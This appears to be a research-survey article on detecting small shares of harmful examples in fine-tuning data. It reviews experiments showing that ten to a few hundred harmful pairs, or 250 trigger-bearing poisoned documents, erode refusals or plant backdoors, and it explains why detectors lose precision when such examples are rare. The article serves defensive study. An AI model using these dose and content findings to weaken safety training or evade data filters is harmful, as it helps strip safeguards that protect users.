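# Detecting a small harmful fraction in mostly benign fine-tuning data

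## What is a mostly benign fine-tuning set with a harmful fraction?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, so that it does one job better or answers in a particular style. The dataset often comes from someone other than the model's developer, such as a company with support chats to summarise or a school with maths problems. In a mostly benign set with a harmful fraction, nearly every example is ordinary material like this, but a small share show the model complying with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. These examples can undo much of that earlier training. They are hard to find before fine-tuning because they are rare and unlabelled, and their number is unknown.

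### Fine-tuning, safety training and refusal

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example is a pair: a prompt, and the response that the model should learn to give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the response:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

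Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights with the same loss.

Safety training uses the same method. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, which are responses that decline the request, typically in words like "I cannot help with that", and train the model on these pairs. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses supply the training signal. Later fine-tuning can undo this behaviour. In *Booster*, which presents a method for hardening safety training against later fine-tuning, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-trained model only on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. The loss fell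 on those pairs and also on harmful answers that the model had never seen. Training on SST-2, a set of film reviews with sentiment labels, slightly raised the loss on harmful answers.

A benign pair might have the prompt "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. How many rolls is that?" and the response "4 × 12 = 48 rolls." A harmful pair might have a prompt asking how to get into a neighbour's bank account and a response that gives the steps. If the response declined instead, the pair would be benign despite the harmful prompt, because the model learns to produce only the response.

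### What a fine-tuning provider can and cannot see

Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The user uploads a file of prompt-response pairs, and the provider trains its own safety-trained model on them and hosts the result. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) points out that the uploaded data may not have been cleaned, and that the provider is liable for what the resulting model produces.

The provider has every row of the file but no record of why the user included it. The same pair explaining how a phishing email works could come from a fraudster or from a firm that trains office staff to spot such emails. The provider may also not be free to read every row. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy, contractual and operational obstacles to full inspection.

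Testing the finished model on its intended task does little to reveal a harmful fraction in the training data. In *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues found similar task accuracy whatever the harmful share. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) compared a model trained only on benign pairs with one trained on a set in which 900 of 3,000 examples were harmful. The first scored 0.511 and the second 0.504 on an automatic measure of how closely answers to benign questions matched reference answers.

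Harmful examples commonly get into a fine-tuning file because a user adds them on purpose or because nobody checked the data. Akram and colleagues describe a user who wants a model that performs its stated task and also produces harmful content on request. Choi and colleagues give the example of a conversational agent that learns from social media interactions, where hate speech and misinformation are mixed with ordinary chat. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a filtering method for providers, allows for both origins. The difference matters for a filter because a deliberate user can choose the number and content of harmful examples to escape detection, whereas unchecked data such as old chat logs doesn't adapt to the filter.

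### The mixture model

Choi and colleagues describe such a dataset with a model from robust statistics, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 to study estimates from partly corrupted data:

P = λ P_harmful + (1 − λ) P_benign

The training examples come from a distribution P, which is a mixture of a distribution of harmful examples, P_harmful, and a distribution of benign examples, P_benign. The contamination ratio, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. Each row of the file independently comes from P_harmful with probability λ and from P_benign with probability 1 − λ.

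Notation varies between papers. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), another method for hardening safety training, attaches λ to the benign part and uses p for the harmful share. In *Booster*, λ is the strength of a penalty term and doesn't describe the data.

The coin picture depends on three assumptions, none of which holds perfectly. The first is that the draws are independent. If they are, a set of 1,000 examples with λ = 10% contains 100 harmful ones on average, and between about 81 and 119 in 95% of cases. At λ = 1% the average is 10 and the range is about 4 to 16, so the count is uncertain even when the ratio is known. Experimenters usually avoid this by fixing the count. In real files, the harmful examples may not be independent. One abusive user can contribute a run of similar conversations to a chat log, and a user who adds harmful data deliberately may write all the harmful pairs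 together.

The model also treats every example as either harmful or benign. Actual responses vary in how harmful they are, from a vague partial answer to full instructions, and some pairs that look harmless also weaken safety, so a yes-or-no label requires choosing a cutoff.

Finally, the rows have no labels, so the provider doesn't know which distribution any row came from. This assumption is the most realistic of the three. It is also the one that makes the problem hard, because with labels the provider could delete the harmful rows.

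### How experiments build mixed sets

Researchers build contaminated sets by adding harmful prompt-response pairs from another source to a task dataset. The benign part is often SAMSum (chat dialogues with summaries), AG News (news items with topic labels), GSM8K (school maths problems) or UltraChat (a large collection of conversations for instruction training). The harmful part often comes from BeaverTails, whose question-and-answer pairs are labelled harmful or benign. Other sources are ToxicChat, which contains real users' exchanges with a chatbot, XSTest-Response, which has harm labels for both prompts and responses, and LAT-Harmful, which pairs harmful questions with answers that comply.

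Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech use 10% harmful data as their default. In both *Vaccine* and *Booster*, the standard set has 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful pairs from BeaverTails. At the same size, *Vaccine* also tests harmful shares from 1% to 20%, and *Booster* from 5% to 20%. *Lisa* tests shares from 5% to 40%, and uses 10% when testing how best to divide training steps between safety data and user data. Hu and colleagues add 100 harmful examples to 1,000 benign ones, for a harmful fraction λ of 9.1%.

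Other groups use far smaller harmful shares. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025), Pan, Shi and colleagues mixed 97 harmful pairs from ToxicChat, or 65 from XSTest-Response, into 41,573 UltraChat examples. They give the harmful share as below 0.025%, but their counts work out to 0.23% and 0.16%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, uses 10,000 UltraChat examples and fewer than 100 unsafe ones.

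| Work | Benign part | Source of harmful part | Harmful examples | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 41,573 from UltraChat, 121 safe responses to unsafe prompts | XSTest-Response | 65 | 0.16% |
| Pan and colleagues | 41,573 from UltraChat, 127 safe responses to unsafe prompts | ToxicChat | 97 | 0.23% |
| *DATE-LM* | 10,000 from UltraChat | ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench | under 100 | under 1% |
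| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 from SAMSum | LAT-Harmful or Anthropic's red-teaming data | 100 | 9.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, *Vaccine* | 900 from SST-2 or AG News | BeaverTails | 100 | 10% |
| Huang and colleagues, *Booster* | 900 from SST-2, AG News or GSM8K | BeaverTails | 100 | 10% |
| Choi and colleagues | 2,100 to 2,700 from BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 300 to 900 | 10% to 30% |

"Low contamination" in this literature therefore means anything from about 0.2% to 30%. Between the first and last rows of the table, the contamination ratio rises by a factor of nearly 200, but the number of harmful examples rises only by a factor of 14, because the sets with the lowest ratios are also the largest.

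It's hard to say which ratio is realistic. Choi and colleagues defend 10% to 30% because most real data is benign, but that reason would support 0.2% just as well. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues argue that high ratios are less common because a provider's ordinary screening would catch them, which somewhat weakens the case for their own default. Someone who read 50 random rows of a file with 100 harmful examples in 1,000 would find five on average, and would miss them all about once in 200 tries. With 65 harmful examples among roughly 41,800, the same reader would have about a 1 in 13 chance of seeing any.

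The source of the benign rows also matters. If they are film reviews and the harmful rows are questions with long answers, a filter can separate them by format alone. Choi and colleagues avoid this by taking both parts from BeaverTails. Pan and colleagues add unsafe prompts with safe responses and count those pairs as benign, so a filter that reacts only to alarming prompts will throw out good safety data. *DATE-LM* includes a similar test, and the tracing methods did substantially worse on it. A score from a set without benign rows that resemble harmful ones probably overstates how well the filter detects harm.

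All of these mixtures are artificial. Choi and colleagues come closest to a natural one in another experiment, which uses 3,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations for preference training. The data contain both harmful and benign dialogues, in unknown proportion.

### Measuring damage and detection

One common measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the fine-tuned model answers harmfully. Papers differ in how they decide which answers are harmful. Hu and colleagues search each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count the attack as successful if they find none. This method is easy to run but rather crude. It counts a garbled answer with no apology as a success, and because the list of phrases includes "do not", dangerous instructions containing those words could be mistaken for a refusal. The rate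 is also less precise when the test set is small. Pan and colleagues test on 30 held-out prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response, so a single changed answer moves the rate by 3.3 or 5 percentage points.

The harmfulness score has two incompatible definitions. Choi and colleagues define it as the fraction of responses that a moderation model released with BeaverTails labels harmful. Huang and colleagues call the same measure the "harmful score". *GradShield* also uses the term "harmful score", but for the average of GPT-4.1's ratings of responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On that scale, a perfectly safe model scores 1, not 0, and an average of 3 could mean that every answer was borderline or that half were clear refusals and half complied fully.

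Papers can define the harmful score the same way and still report scores that aren't comparable. In *Vaccine*, a Llama-2-7B model given ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples had a harmful score of 48.6%. In *Booster*, the equivalent model scored 1.3%. Both papers use the BeaverTails moderation model and fine-tune on SST-2, but they differ in the data and length of safety training, among other settings. Harmful scores are therefore useful mainly for comparison with the baseline in the same paper.

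Detection has its own measures, which compare the rows a filter flags with the true labels. The experimenter has those labels, but a provider would not.

- Recall is the share of harmful examples that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign examples that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful.

Suppose a set has 900 benign and 100 harmful examples, and a filter flags 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the benign ones. Recall is 90%, the false-positive rate is 5%, and precision is 90 out of 135, or 67%. Removing the flagged examples leaves 10 harmful examples in the training data and discards 45 benign ones.

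Many filters give each example a score and flag everything above a threshold. All three numbers depend on that threshold, so papers also report AUROC and AUPRC, which summarise performance over all thresholds. Pan and colleagues instead flag the 100 examples with the highest scores and compute precision and recall from those. The XSTest-Response set has only 65 harmful examples, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 65%.

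## How few harmful examples are enough to weaken safety?

Ten harmful examples can be enough to weaken safety if the fine-tuning set contains nothing else. Mixing 100 harmful examples with 1,000 benign ones removed nearly all refusals in one experiment and few in another. Much of that difference is due to the content of the harmful examples, though the learning rate and the other examples in the file also matter. The number of harmful examples probably predicts the damage better than their share of the data does, but the best evidence for this comes from a different kind of attack.

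### The first results, from 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with no benign data. They took the examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records people's attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and checked by hand that each one was harmful. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the training set. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and used the share of answers with the worst rating as their main measure.

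For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, 80.3% with 50 and 80.0% with 100. The ten-example run on Llama-2 took only five gradient steps, or adjustments to the model's weights.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat on larger sets of harmful examples. The original model answered none of 200 held-out harmful questions. It answered 93.0% of them after training on 50 question-answer pairs, 99.5% after 100 pairs, and all of them after 500 or 2,000. They also trained eight models from five organisations on 100 pairs each, and all eight then answered at least 98% of the questions.

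The damage spread to topics and languages that were not in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which they had left out of training. The training pairs came from other categories that OpenAI's rules restricted at the time, some of them fairly mild, such as legal opinions and health advice. The pairs were all in English, yet the 13B model afterwards answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

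In both papers, all the fine-tuning data is harmful (λ = 100%). They therefore show how few harmful examples are enough when no benign data is mixed in, as when someone fine-tunes an open model at home. A provider, however, receives a file that also contains hundreds or thousands of ordinary rows, which might reduce the harmful examples' effect.

### Harmful shares from 10% upwards

Two later papers varied the harmful share but kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 BeaverTails pairs, and Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from SAMSum and LAT-Harmful. The table gives their results without data filtering.

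| λ | Harmful examples of 3,000 (Choi and colleagues) | Harmfulness score | Harmful examples of 1,000 (Hu and colleagues) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 35.2% | 100 | 95% |
| 15% | 450 | 37.3% | | |
| 20% | 600 | 39.4% | | |
| 25% | 750 | 39.9% | | |
| 30% | 900 | 40.9% | 300 | 98% |
| 50% | | | 500 | 98% |
| 70% | | | 700 | 99% |
| 90% | | | 900 | 97% |

In the Llama-2 sweep, tripling the number of harmful examples added only 5.7 percentage points to the score. When Choi and colleagues trained on just the benign part of their 30% set, the model still scored 32.0%, so most of the score comes from the benign part and the 900 harmful examples add about nine points. They suspect that some BeaverTails pairs labeled benign also weaken safety. Vicuna-7B scored higher throughout but rose similarly, from 40.5% at λ = 10% to 43.8% at 25%.

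Llama-3.1's ASR rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 95% at λ = 10%, then stayed between 95% and 99% with up to 800 more harmful examples. Hu and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful questions, so the differences within that range are mostly noise. GPT-4.1's average rating of the answers also barely changed, staying between 4.97 and 4.99 on a scale where 5 is the worst.

This flattening is called saturation. ASR can't exceed 100%, so once a model answers nearly every harmful question, further harmful training can barely raise it. Later harmful examples also usually change the weights less, because the loss on a harmful pair is high while the model still tends to refuse and falls as the model learns to comply. The scores of Choi and colleagues may also be nearing a ceiling, but a lower one, because they count harmful answers among all test questions, including some labeled benign. A model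 that complied with every question would therefore probably score well below 100%.

Hu and colleagues also recorded how quickly refusals disappear. They fine-tuned three models on 100 examples drawn from LAT-Harmful and SAMSum, and tracked the most likely first word of the reply to a harmful question. That word changed from "I", as in "I cannot", to "Sure" after 10 to 15 gradient steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and after 20 to 25 for Llama-2. At the group's usual batch size of eight examples per step, 15 steps use at most 120 examples. The smallest number of harmful examples in their sweep is 100, repeated over three epochs, so the model is trained on a harmful example 300 times. That is probably well past the point where refusals collapse.

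Neither sweep shows where the damage begins. In the Llama-3.1 setting, the whole rise happens somewhere between 0 and 100 harmful examples. The same group found that a model trained only on benign data kept an average rating near 1, the safest possible, so benign training doesn't explain the rise. In the Llama-2 setting, the first 300 harmful examples may add about three points to the score from benign data alone, but that comparison uses a benign set of a different size.

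Other experiments only partly fill the gap. *Vaccine* tests harmful shares as low as 1%, or 10 examples in 1,000, but its baseline model already scored badly after clean fine-tuning, so the results are a poor guide to where damage begins in a model that refuses reliably. Akram and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 500 harmful examples and no benign ones, after first hardening the models against such training. Each model refused all ten test prompts before the harmful fine-tuning and only two to five afterwards. The researchers didn't test a model without the hardening, and they leave mixed sets with varying harmful shares to future work.

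The 2023 result for Llama-2-7B-Chat is therefore still the clearest evidence of how damage rises with the number of harmful examples. Ten examples did about 60% as much damage as 100. That fine-tuning set contained no benign examples, so the result may not apply directly to a mixed set.

### The kind of harmful example

The content of the harmful examples can matter as much as their number. Hu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 SAMSum dialogues and changed only the source of the harmful examples, keeping the model and training settings the same. With examples from LAT-Harmful, the attack success rate was 98% and the average rating of the answers was 4.96, compared with 16% and 1.31 with Anthropic's red-teaming data.

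Their explanation is that each LAT-Harmful pair is a plain harmful question with a fully compliant answer. The test prompts are direct harmful requests too, so LAT-Harmful also resembles the test more closely than red-teaming conversations do.

That can't be the full explanation, because Qi and colleagues also used red-teaming data from Anthropic, and 100 examples produced rates of 80.0% on Llama-2 and 91.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, they trained for five epochs rather than three, used no benign data, and added an instruction to every training and test prompt telling the model to do as the user asked. The selection of examples may matter most. Qi and colleagues checked that every example was harmful, whereas Hu and colleagues describe no such check. Red-teaming attempts can fail, so an unchecked sample may include conversations in which the chatbot declined or gave a vague answer. Those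 rows would count as benign, and the real λ in Hu and colleagues' experiment would be below 9.1%.

Benign labels also don't reliably predict damage, so a count of harmful examples can mislead if the labelling is poor. When Choi and colleagues trained on the mixed HH-RLHF dialogues, the model's harmfulness score was 18.7%. When they trained on benign BeaverTails pairs, with every example labelled harmful removed, the score was 32.0% on the same kind of test.

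The choice of benign task made little difference in the GradShield experiments. With 100 LAT-Harmful examples mixed into 1,000 rows of news classification, school maths or science questions, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 96% and 99%. Hu and colleagues also tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on dialogue summaries, and the ASR was in the same range. These rates are all close to the maximum, though, so they could hide differences that would appear with fewer harmful examples.

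### Does the number matter more than the share?

Varying the number of harmful examples in a dataset of fixed size can't show whether their number or their share weakens safety, because the two rise together. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the number of harmful examples constant and change the amount of benign data.

One reason to expect the number of harmful rows to matter is that every row contributes to the weight changes once per epoch. If K rows are harmful and training runs for E epochs, the harmful rows make K × E contributions, however many benign rows there are. For example, 100 harmful rows make 300 contributions over three epochs. Increasing the number of benign rows from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the harmful fraction λ from 9.1% to 0.1%, but the harmful rows still make 300 contributions.

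What the benign rows do in the meantime also matters. For small changes to the weights under plain gradient descent, the damage is roughly

damage ≈ (ηE / B) × [K·h + (N − K)·b]

where η is the learning rate (which scales the size of each step) and B is the batch size. The quantity h is the amount by which an average harmful row lowers the model's tendency to refuse, and b is the same quantity for an average benign row.

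If benign rows have no effect on refusal, b is zero, and only the number of harmful rows matters. If many benign rows are themselves refusals, b is negative, and adding more of them offsets the harm. If benign rows slightly weaken refusal, b is positive, and adding more of them weakens it further.

The result also depends on when training stops. Some training runs last for a fixed number of steps, T, rather than a fixed number of epochs. A larger set then gets fewer passes, and the formula becomes

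damage ≈ ηT × [λ·h + (1 − λ)·b]

Here only the share of harmful examples matters. Fine-tuning commonly runs for a set number of epochs, as it does in most of the experiments above, so the first version usually applies. Both versions treat h and b as constants, but they stop being constant once the model has largely learned to comply.

In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues deleted rows at random from their mixed sets before training. This left the harmful share about the same but reduced the number of harmful rows. If only the share mattered, the harmfulness score should have stayed about the same, but it fell by between 1.8 and 3.4 points at all five contamination ratios. This is a small piece of evidence that the share is not the only cause. It doesn't show that the harmful rows alone were responsible, because the deletion also removed benign rows, which seem to do some damage in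 this dataset.

The strongest evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each designed to teach the model to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect.

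In most of these runs, the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues note, citing Bowen and colleagues (2024), that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could have made up for the dilution. Two further experiments make that explanation less likely. They trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and continued training a single 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

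The fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, and the amount of ordinary data mixed in had minimal effect.

These experiments resemble the problem of a mixed fine-tuning set, but their poisoned examples contain a trigger, and the models still refused harmful requests without it. The training sets contained one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example, so training encouraged the models to treat the two cases differently. The harmful examples elsewhere in this section have no trigger, and they cause a general loss of refusal.

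Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, with and without a trigger in the harmful examples. When the harmful examples had no trigger, the model gave the worst kind of answer to 23.0% of harmful prompts. When they had one, the rate was 4.2% for prompts without the trigger and 63.3% for prompts with it.

The rule that the number of harmful examples matters, rather than their share of the data, probably holds best for backdoors. Clean data almost never contains the trigger, so it barely trains against the triggered behaviour, and b is close to zero. Ordinary harmful examples are counteracted more, because every refusal in the benign data teaches the opposite response to similar requests. The rule should therefore carry over to general loss of refusal when the benign rows are unrelated tasks such as summaries or maths problems, and less well when they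 include safety data. No experiment described here tests this directly by keeping the untriggered harmful examples fixed and increasing the amount of benign data over a wide range.

If the rule carries over, a large file can weaken safety even when its share of harmful examples is low. The sets of Pan and colleagues, at about 0.2% contamination, hold nearly as many harmful examples as a 1,000-row set at 10%. A provider that tolerated 1% in a file of 100,000 rows would let through 1,000 harmful examples, ten times the number that produced an ASR of 95% in the GradShield sweep.

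### What training settings and benign rows change

The formula suggests that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch should increase the damage, since a smaller batch means more steps per epoch. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, even though nobody had added harmful examples to the data.

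Extra epochs had less effect than the formula implies. With 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate barely depended on the number of epochs, presumably because it was already close to its ceiling. On Alpaca, more epochs didn't always raise the rate either. The paper suggests this is because overfitting makes the model worse at answering any question, including a harmful one.

The spacing of the harmful examples also seems to matter slightly. In backdoor experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many of them into each batch. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data, and dense batches spread the same examples over fewer steps. In an ordinary shuffled file with a small harmful fraction, the harmful examples are already spread thinly. At λ = 10% and a batch size of eight,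 about 57% of batches contain at least one harmful example and so push the model somewhat towards compliance. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data alone slowly weakened a backdoor, though at rates they couldn't explain.

The content of the benign rows makes a larger difference. One epoch on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so benign data of this kind weakens safety even without harmful examples. Refusals have the opposite effect. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 91.8%. It fell to 72.1% when they added 10 harmful prompts with refusals, to 26.4% with 50, and to 23.0% with 100.

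Comparing these figures with the GradShield result shows that λ can be a poor guide to how much safety weakens. With 100 refusals, the harmful share was 50% and the rate was 23.0%. With 1,000 dialogue summaries, the harmful share was only 9.1%, but the ASR was 98%. The size of the gap means little because the models, harmful examples and measures all differ, but the lower share had the higher rate, which is the reverse of what the shares alone would suggest.

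The table below lists the amount of harmful data used in each paper. The last two columns use each paper's own measure, so they show roughly how much each model changed but can't be compared across papers.

| Work | Model | Harmful examples | λ | K × E | Harmful answers without them | Harmful answers with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 100% | 50 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
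| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 100% | 50 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 100% | 1,500 | 0% | 99.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100, LAT-Harmful | 9.1% | 300 | 4% | 98% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100, red-teaming data | 9.1% | 300 | 4% | 16% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 900 | 30% | 3,600 | 32.0%, after benign training | 40.9% |

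The last row has the largest dose but one of the smallest changes. The learning rate explains part of this. Choi and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002, and Hu and colleagues used 0.0001, five times as high, with LoRA settings of the same size. The dose of 3,600 contributions is 12 times the dose of 300, but only about 2.4 times as large when each is multiplied by its learning rate. The larger dose still has the smaller effect after this adjustment, so the rest of the gap must come from the examples, the models and the measures, which these experiments don't separate.

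## Why does an accurate detector still struggle when harmful examples are rare?

A detector can correctly classify 90% of harmful examples and 98% of benign ones and still be wrong about most of the examples it flags. When harmful examples are rare, there are so many more benign ones that even a small error rate on the benign examples produces more false alarms than correct flags. Rarity also makes detectors hard to compare, because AUPRC changes with the contamination ratio, AUROC doesn't reflect that ratio, and researchers often estimate both metrics from fewer than 100 harmful examples.

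### From recall and false-positive rate to precision

Take a file of N rows, of which λN are harmful and (1 − λ)N are benign. A filter with recall r flags rλN of the harmful rows. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − λ)N of the benign ones. Precision is the harmful share of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = λr / (λr + (1 − λ)f)

If the provider deletes every flagged row, (1 − r)λN harmful rows and (1 − f)(1 − λ)N benign rows stay in the file. The harmful share of the remaining data is therefore

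residual share = λ(1 − r) / (λ(1 − r) + (1 − λ)(1 − f))

The table applies both formulas to a file of 10,000 rows and a filter with r = 90% and f = 2%.

| λ | Harmful examples | Harmful rows flagged | Benign rows flagged | Precision | Harmful rows left | Rows kept | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% | 100 | 8,920 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 | 9,712 | 0.10% |
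| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 | 9,791 | 0.01% |

The number of benign rows flagged hardly changes, because benign rows make up most of the file in every case. The number of harmful rows flagged falls by a factor of 100, and that alone lowers precision from 83% to 4%. This assumes that r and f stay constant as λ falls, which is reasonable for a guard model that reads each row separately. A method that looks for patterns across the whole file could also lose recall, since it has fewer harmful rows to learn from.

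The same formula is easier to use when written with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × (r / f)

For this filter, r / f is 45, so a flag multiplies the odds that a row is harmful by 45. At λ = 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:1. At λ = 0.1%, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:22, so a flagged row is still probably benign.

Deleting the flagged rows cuts the harmful share roughly tenfold at all three ratios, but the number of harmful rows left differs. At λ = 10%, most flags are correct, but 100 harmful rows remain, as many as Hu and colleagues needed to remove nearly all refusals in their sweep. At λ = 0.1%, most flags are wrong, but only one harmful row remains. Precision alone therefore doesn't show whether the cleaned file is safe.

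If the provider deletes flagged rows automatically, the user loses 2% of the benign data in each case. If people check the flagged rows first, at a minute each, checking takes 18 hours at λ = 10%, about five hours at 1% and three and a half hours at 0.1%, but the time per harmful row found rises from just over a minute to 23 minutes.

A provider also has to screen files with no harmful rows. This filter would flag about 200 rows in a clean file of 10,000, though by chance the count would vary between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases. The file with ten harmful rows produces about 209 flags, so the provider can't tell it from a clean one by counting flags. The file with 100 harmful rows produces 288 and would stand out if the provider knew the false-positive rate for that kind of data.

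### Why the false-positive rate matters most

This problem arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson derived the same precision formula from Bayes' theorem and applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, a detector with only 70% recall still has 58% precision. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is only about 2%, even with perfect recall.

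The same pattern holds in fine-tuning files, though they are less extreme. In the file with ten harmful rows, raising recall from 90% to 100% would raise precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.09%, or nine false flags among 9,990 benign rows.

Axelsson also considered how people respond to alarms. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took them to show that most operators stop trusting a warning device when half of its alarms are false. If reviewers of training data behave similarly, 4% precision would do more than take up their time, because a reviewer who has just approved 20 harmless rows may approve the next one without reading it properly.

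Human review can still be practical if the filter flags few enough rows. Pan and colleagues used a guard model to flag candidates among more than 40,000 rows, then had people check those candidates because guard models can have high false-positive rates. The model always flagged fewer than 200 rows, so its false-positive rate on that data must have been below 0.5%.

### AUROC and AUPRC

A stricter threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, so a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Researchers often estimate it with average precision, which is the mean of the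 precision values at each harmful example's position in the ranking.

A six-row file shows how AUROC and average precision differ. Suppose a filter ranks the rows, from most to least suspicious, as harmful, benign, harmful, benign, benign, benign. The filter ranks the harmful row higher in seven of the eight possible harmful-benign pairs, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first harmful row and 2/3 at the second, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.83.

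If each benign row is replaced by ten, 70 of the 80 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is still 0.875. But the second harmful row moves from third place to twelfth, so precision there is only 2/12, and average precision falls to 0.58. AUROC stays the same because it measures the share of harmful-benign pairs in the right order, which doesn't depend on how many benign rows there are. Someone reading down the list, however, now has to read ten benign rows instead of one before reaching the second harmful row.

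*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is the usual source on this difference. In one of its simulations, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positive examples and wrongly flagged 160 of 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve meant 1,600 false positives, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25% while AUROC stayed at 0.8.

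They found a similar problem in real data when they tested five programs that search for a certain type of gene. The test set had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, so 0.8% were positive. That ratio and count are close to those in some fine-tuning experiments. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of 0.054. Another program had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the AUPRC.

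AUROC and AUPRC can rank two filters differently because most of the ROC curve covers false-positive rates too high to use. In a file with 9,990 benign rows, a rate of 10% means 999 false alarms, and nine-tenths of the curve's horizontal axis lies beyond that point. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking puts over half of the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038. Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one filter's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, so the two measures can rank filters differently only when the curves cross.

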